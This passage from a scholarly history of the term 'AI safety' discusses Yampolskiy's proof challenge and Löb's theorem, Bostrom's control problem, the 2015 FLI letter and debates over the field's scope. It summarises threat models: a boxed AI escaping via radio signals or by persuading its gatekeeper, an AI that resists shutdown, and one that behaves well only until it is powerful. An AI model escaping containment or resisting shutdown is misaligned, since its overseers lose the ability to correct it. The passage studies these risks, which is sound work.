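If a system gives its makers a valid proof, the proof's value depends on what it proves. A proof that nobody will come to harm needs a model of the world, and it fails wherever that model is wrong.

A statement about goals is more manageable. Let *U*₀ be the first version's goal and *U*ₙ the goal of the *n*-th. The 2012 challenge then requires a proof that *U*ₙ = *U*₀ for every *n*, along with a *U*₀ that is good for people. The first part concerns code, so mathematics can at least be applied to it. But a machine whose only goal was to cover the Earth with solar panels could meet that requirement perfectly. Once the goal is preserved, safety depends on *U*₀, and Yampolskiy and Fox described human values as complex, inconsistent and different from one person to the next. Harper's objection to formal methods, that the specification itself may be unsafe, applies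 fully here.

Even the part about code is hard, and Yampolskiy and Fox named one reason, Löb's theorem. Let *T* be the formal system in which the AI reasons, and let □*P* mean "*T* proves *P*". The theorem holds that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* also proves *P*. It causes trouble in this way:

1. An AI considers replacing itself with a smarter version that will act only after proving, in *T*, that the action is safe.
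2. To approve this successor in general, the AI must show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe: □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), for every action *a*.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this for a given action only if *T* also proves outright that the action is safe.
4. General approval would therefore require a proof that every action is safe, and some actions are not.

The AI could instead approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before it, and the challenge involves thousands of generations.

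The theorem still allows proofs about particular upgrades. Engineers could keep a small, fixed proof checker outside the AI and use it to check each new version against the same specification, much as Gordon's rovers rechecked their plans. The same difficulty arises, however, when a successor's behaviour depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

Yampolskiy and Fox also reported the objection that errors multiply as systems grow more complex, so one bug, or a short circuit after the design is finished, could void the guarantee. They answered that the AI would help preserve its goals. This is the Gandhi argument again, and it helps only if the AI's original goals were right.

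Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness, and looked for ways to make it more probable. Their approach is closer to ordinary safety engineering than Yampolskiy's proposal, because it treats safety as a matter of degree. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* considers the safety of "heuristic" AGI, which may be just as impossible to work out in advance, and mentions Goertzel's plan of learning from early systems as a possible way around this.

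### The four cases again

The 2012 proposal largely does not cover the clinical adviser in (a), which has faulty dosing rules. Yampolskiy and Fox thought narrow AI did not threaten humanity's existence and saw no need to restrict research on it. A proof that a system's goals will not change would also not correct a wrong dose.

For the same reason, the challenge does not cover the robot in (b) that injures a bystander, unless the robot is an AGI. Even then, the challenge covers the injury only if the robot's bad values caused it, not if the robot failed to see the bystander.

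The challenge was made for case (c), the self-improving system with an unintended goal, but the result depends on when the goal went wrong. If the goal drifted during an upgrade, the required proof would fail and reveal the problem. If the goal was wrong from the start, a proof that the system had kept it would succeed and certify the wrong goal.

In (d), an AI that served humanity's values would refuse its malicious owner, as a Friendly AI would. But Yampolskiy and Fox also wrote that machines should do exactly what "we" want, without explaining who decides when people disagree. An owner who chose the values could leave out humanity's, and a review board would be the only safeguard.

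Yampolskiy later widened the field to cover more of these cases. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed past failures of AI that included a factory robot that grabbed and killed a man, and predicted that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not. They also endorsed the view that a safety mechanism which cannot resist malicious people does not count as a working one. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.)

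### Yampolskiy's later doubts

The same 2016 paper says that AI safety aims to let no attack past its safeguards, and that this is unachievable because every security system eventually fails. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He complained that researchers had assumed the problem was solvable without showing that it was, though he had made the same assumption in his own 2011 challenge.

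He distinguished four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would be good for them.

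Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control uses a paradox. Someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!", and whether it obeys or not, it has failed to follow an order. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible command, but not that the machine is dangerous, since a designer could have it reject contradictory orders without losing anything that anyone needs.

His argument about delegated control is stronger. An AI that acts on what people would want after long reflection serves an imagined later humanity. If people today reject those wishes, the AI must override people today or change them. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in 2004, when he treated wishes that people today would find hard to understand as less trustworthy. Yampolskiy saw the two middle kinds of control as compromises that give up some safety for control, or the reverse, and guarantee neither.

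He concluded that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", which a safety engineer would find unremarkable. Yampolskiy replied that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This cannot be literally true, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is far better than an even chance, but he was right that one failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

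The 2022 argument does not quite refute the earlier challenge, because Yampolskiy now wanted humanity to be both safe and in control, while in 2012 he and Fox had asked for good values that last, which an AI could have while running everything. The argument does remove the hope of certainty, the main thing that set AI safety engineering apart from other attempts to make AI less dangerous.

### Who first wrote "AI safety"?

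According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, Yampolskiy coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as its shorthand. They allowed that someone might have used the phrase informally before, but said that, as far as they knew, he was the "first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and to bring it popularity". The earliest work they cited for it was the 2011 conference paper, so the 2010 date is supported only by their own statement.

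The peer-review part of the claim is easier to support. According to PT-AI, papers went through two stages of review, and the conference volume appeared in September 2012 with a copyright date of 2013. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Yampolskiy's chapter at pages 389 to 396. However, the chapter's title does not use "AI safety" as a name on its own and can simply mean safety engineering applied to AI. By their 2012 paper, Yampolskiy and Fox were using the phrase "AI safety research", in which "AI safety" clearly names a subject.

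The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, honoured Yampolskiy in 2025. Its *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* credits him with coining the term in the 2011 publication. It omits the 2016 paper's qualifications that the claim covers only peer-reviewed work and that the term may have been used informally earlier, although it recommends that paper.

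Two earlier texts bear on the claim. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mentioned one themselves in a footnote, Rodd's 1995 article "Safe AI". Its title describes a kind of system, not a field, so it does not contradict them. The other is the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, in which Yudkowsky and colleagues listed research on "AI safety technologies" among their groundwork. If that wording is original, they were using the phrase in the same year Yampolskiy is supposed to have coined it. But the copy now in circulation is a reissue that carries the institute's later name, MIRI, and includes a reference with an access date of May 2012. Somebody therefore edited the document after 2010, and only an original copy could settle whether the phrase was there.

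Some mailing-list discussions came close to the phrase "AI safety". In November 2000, a month after Yudkowsky's message about "friendly AI" research, More told the Extropians list in *AI safeguards* about plans for a retreat to discuss whether safeguards on AI were feasible. More was president of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to transcend human limits. Hibbard's page of links to the 2003 dispute, *SIAI critique*, mentions a draft regulation for "safe AI". Four web searches for the exact phrase "AI safety" found no use before 2010. This is weak evidence, because the searches did not cover the archives of the SL4 mailing list, the blog Overcoming Bias or the early LessWrong, where people often discussed these problems.

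Two lists of the field's names omit "AI safety". Philosophy Now gives five names: Machine Morality, Machine Ethics, Friendly AI, Artificial Morality and Roboethics. Yampolskiy and Fox gave eleven in 2012. In January of that year, the introduction to the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel described the Singularity Institute as studying "AGI safety". People may well have put the words "AI" and "safety" together earlier, but there is little sign that they used them as the name of a field.

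Popularity is the weakest part of the claim. To show that the name had caught on, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cited eleven web pages, including ones from the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. The pages show that people were using the phrase by 2016, but not where they had learned it. The best evidence of influence is a post by MIRI (2014) on the groundwork for "AI safety engineering", Yampolskiy's full name for the field. MIRI knew his work, since it had issued his paper with Fox under its earlier name. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, instead links the field's more standardised vocabulary to the online communities and research centres of the 2000s, and its account of that period focuses on Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

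## Control problem, robust and beneficial AI, and the spread of the label in 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book that brought worries about self-improving AI to a much wider audience. He called the central difficulty the "control problem". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking for research on "robust and beneficial" AI. By the middle of 2016 researchers were instead calling the field "AI safety", a phrase the letter did not contain.

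### The control problem

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) quotes Bostrom's definition of the "control problem" as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". The term covers confining an AI as well as giving it good goals, because it names the problem, whereas "Friendly AI" names one kind of solution.

Bostrom considered both approaches and mostly found ways for a superintelligence to defeat them. An AI sealed in a computer with no means of acting on the world might send radio waves by moving the electrons in its circuits, or persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles.

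The control problem also leaves open who should be in control. A superintelligence that carried out a cruel owner's wishes would be under control but not Friendly. Bostrom dealt with this separately, through a "common good principle". In *The Road Ahead*, his slides for FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, he stated it as a rule that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

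How urgent the problem is depends on how fast an AI could improve. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains, Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does all the work itself, the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel out.

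Brundage admired the book but thought it had not settled which is more likely. He cited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who suspected that growing complexity might stall progress in AI, which in Bostrom's terms means steeply rising recalcitrance. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them all.

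Agar accepted that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that had decided to wipe them out, but argued that Bostrom's thought experiments do not show that AI research is likely to produce one. He expected the ability to plan and act to arrive gradually. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar therefore thought the control problem was like making better car batteries, a problem that engineers have not yet solved but can expect to solve by continuing their current work.

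Agar made the same point about likelihood as Goertzel, and it was just as fair. The comparison with batteries is weaker, because engineers can measure a battery's range at every step. The Singularity Institute had argued that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful. If so, good behaviour in weak systems doesn't reliably show how powerful ones would behave.

### The open letter and its research priorities

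About 80 people, including AI researchers, industry leaders, economists and lawyers, met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The short letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), names no specific danger and sums up its aim in the clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

In an attached document of the same name, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explain that "beneficial" means beneficial to society and "robust" means that the benefits are guaranteed. Making AI beneficial raises questions for economists and lawyers, such as how to limit unemployment and inequality, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how to protect privacy. Robustness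 is mostly a matter for computer scientists. Russell and colleagues divide it into four problems and discuss each one both for the short term and for AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

| Problem | Question | Short-term example | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that the core of an operating system matches its specification | Verifying an AI that modifies itself many times |
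| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, keeps dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again | Teaching an AI human concepts that still hold in radically new situations |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorised access? | Closing software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug | Containing an AI that might itself be the attacker |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Passing control between a self-driving car and its driver | Building an AI that does not resist shutdown |

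Russell and colleagues explained the difference between verification and validity with a formula. A proof about an AI system has the form φ → ψ, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner had the wrong ψ, since its designers should have asked for a clean floor. No further proof can rule out this kind of mistake. Harper raised the same objection to formal methods.

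*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* uses an off switch to illustrate a problem with long-term control. If designers make an AI value shutdown too little, it will resist being shut down. If they make it value shutdown too much, it will try to get people to press the switch. If they make it indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is poor. Russell and colleagues nevertheless thought the problem looked tractable.

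Using the same headings for both periods grouped work on self-driving cars with work on superintelligence. Some of the work applies to both, such as better methods for proving things about whole systems from proofs about their parts. Other work has little in common beyond the heading. The difficulty in long-term control is that a system may resist human intervention, whereas a self-driving car does not resist when its driver takes the wheel.

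In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gave a different reason for joining them. He thought human-level AI was at least decades away. He argued that researchers needed all of that time and should begin with present problems, such as making systems transparent and easier to verify.

Russell and colleagues defended the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They added that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a good reply to anyone who is certain that advanced AI will never come. But an insurer promises to pay after a fire, and nobody could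 promise that this research would reduce the danger. The argument therefore also assumes that the research is likely to help, which is easier to accept for the "modest investment" they had in mind than for a large one.

### Who signed, and when

CSER's notice of 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), reported over 70 signatures. A week later there were more than 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. The magazine of the main American AI society reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that gave the total as nearly 7,000. Russell and colleagues gave a figure of over 8,000 in the version of their document posted in February 2016. The text of FLI's page also gives over 8,000, but the counter on the page reads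 11,251.

That page also dates the letter to 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter appeared. Conn (2015) reports in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, that the institute launched a new website that October. This probably explains the later date.

The early signatories included people who had disagreed for years, such as Yudkowsky and his critics Hibbard and Goertzel. They also included Yampolskiy, the heads of major AI laboratories, and Weld and Etzioni, who had designed the planner that protects files from deletion. So many could agree partly because the letter committed them to very little. It did not mention superintelligence, which appears only in the attached document.

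Neither text contains the phrase "AI safety". Russell and colleagues used engineers' vocabulary, such as "safety-critical" systems and "long-term safety", but not as the name of a subject. They also quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can make them safe.

### The four cases under the new terms

The clinical adviser in (a) has a validity problem because its dosing rules are faulty. Its code may satisfy ψ perfectly, but ψ specifies a harmful dose.

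When the robot in (b) injures a bystander, the fault may lie in either half of the formula. The designers may have assumed that nobody would walk into the work area, or they may have forgotten to require the robot to avoid people. An emergency stop would fall under control, and the question of who pays for the injury would fall under law.

The self-improving system in (c) belongs to the long-term list. Russell and colleagues had no method for it and wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could overcome the logical obstacle to verifying such systems, which Yampolskiy and Fox had encountered in Löb's theorem.

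In (d), the system that obeys a malicious owner can pass every test of robustness. Security research would keep out only unauthorised people, and the owner is authorised. The system fails only because it is not beneficial, and on this problem Russell and colleagues offered questions rather than techniques, such as whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, and whether a ban would be enforceable. The phrase "what we want them to do" obscures this gap because it does not specify who "we" are.

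Bostrom's narrower term, the "control problem," covers cases (a) and (b) only if the machine is superintelligent. Case (c) is exactly what he meant by it. If the system in (d) were superintelligent, its owner would have solved the control problem, and everyone else would be worse off as a result.

### How "AI safety" caught on

At the Puerto Rico meeting, Bostrom was already using "AI safety" to name a group of people. He recommended more collaboration between AI developers and the "AI safety community", and wanted that community to produce "hirable safety experts". On the same slide he called the problem the "control problem". The conference programme did not use "AI safety". Its session on the intelligence explosion covered whether "friendly AI" was possible.

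CSER's 11 January notice divided people in the same way. It said that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed the letter, and put Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in the second group. It put Stuart Russell in the first, although he had helped to write the research agenda.

Four days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave FLI $10 million for research. In a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*, Musk said that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them. The letter they had signed used the phrase "robust and beneficial" instead. Musk's tweet about the gift also called the subject "artificial intelligence safety".

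The organisations involved had not settled on a name. CSER (2015) said the gift was for "safe and beneficial" AI. In FLI's own announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) wrote only of keeping AI beneficial.

On 1 July FLI awarded about $7 million of the money, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. The projects varied widely. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, they included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control and a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, which received $1.5 million. In December Conn called all 37 "AI safety research teams", extending the name to much of the letter's agenda, but she still used "beneficial AI" for the wider movement.

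FLI renamed the conference too. Its 11 January notice, *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), used the original title, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". A page dated 12 October puts a new heading, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), above the old title and programme. The change may have come earlier, because a footnote in an archived reference article, *Future of Life Institute*, gives the new heading with an access date of 19 January. This is weak evidence, since an editor could have updated the heading without changing the date. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cited the renamed page, among others, for the popularity of the name "AI safety".

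*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, brought the phrase "AI safety" into mainstream machine learning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. They quote its concern with "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design of real-world AI systems. That description applies to both the clinical adviser and a superintelligence. Two of the paper's authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the letter.

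### A bid for respectability?

David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, thinks people worried about human extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, by broadening it to include problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. He says some of these people later promoted the term "AI existential safety" because the broader name had diluted the original concern.

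The broadening shows in the priorities document, which put car crashes and superintelligence under the same headings, and in FLI's grants, which paid for work on both. But the name is older than Krueger's account suggests. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote of "AI safety research" in 2012, as did Muehlhauser, and all three were mainly concerned with superhuman AI. The story is also complicated because FLI first broadened the subject in 2015 under the name "robust and beneficial", and "AI safety" spread to the broader subject afterwards, partly through Musk and the press.

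The motive is harder to establish. Bostrom called in his slides for "mutual understanding and trust" between AI developers and the safety community, and Conn was delighted that a newspaper had declared the movement mainstream. Both are consistent with a wish for acceptance, but they don't show that anyone chose the words "AI safety" to gain it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reason for starting with present-day problems may also have been sincere.

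### Did an engineering concept expand?

Fearnley and Habli instead start from the safety engineers' definition of "safety" and argue that it has undergone "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. They say the term has spread outwards to existential risk and social injustice, and downwards to milder harms such as poor emotional wellbeing.

This order is right for the word "safe" on its own, since Fox was writing about safe expert systems in 1990, well before anyone published a theory of Friendly AI. But the order is closer to the reverse for "AI safety" as the name of a field. Early users of the phrase already had superintelligence in mind, and its use for dosing programs and cars came later. Fearnley and Habli's sources for the existential meaning date from 2020 or after, so they don't cover this earlier history.

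They also attribute the widening largely to changes in AI, such as systems that learn continually and converse fluently on any subject. That may explain the new attention to emotional harm, which they connect with chatbots, but it cannot explain why Yudkowsky worried about extinction in 2001, when no such systems existed.

Extinction is also not obviously a new kind of harm, since killing everyone clearly damages human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. Their reply is fair for scenarios in which people survive under a machine's control, but not for the extinction scenarios that dominated the early texts.

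The 2015 document supports them better on social harms. Russell and colleagues discussed inequality and privacy under "beneficial", separately from the technical work on robustness. Fearnley and Habli show that by 2023 the British government was discussing bias and labour market disruption as AI safety issues.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the view that AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering, which might follow if the engineers had the concept first. If the view means only that both fields try to reduce harm, the reference to engineering adds nothing. If it means that AI safety must use engineering methods, it excludes work that most people in the field would count, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, or proposals to license large AI models.

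The second half of the dilemma depends on a narrow view of engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards before they occur, and asking whether an AI would resist shutdown looks like much the same work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves classify research on badly specified rewards as hazard analysis. Safety engineers also work with regulators and independent assessors, so a licensing scheme would be familiar to them. The argument is stronger against purely conceptual work, such as asking which human values an AI should have.

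Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They also reject the view that AI safety concerns only catastrophes from future systems, though they say this view is as old as the phrase itself. Their evidence for its age is an undated statement from MIRI, but the papers of 2012 support the claim. By their definition, Friendly AI and Fox's 1990 work on medical software were both AI safety. Much of the 2015 letter's agenda would also qualify, but research aimed only at increasing AI's benefits would not, though the word "beneficial" had covered it.
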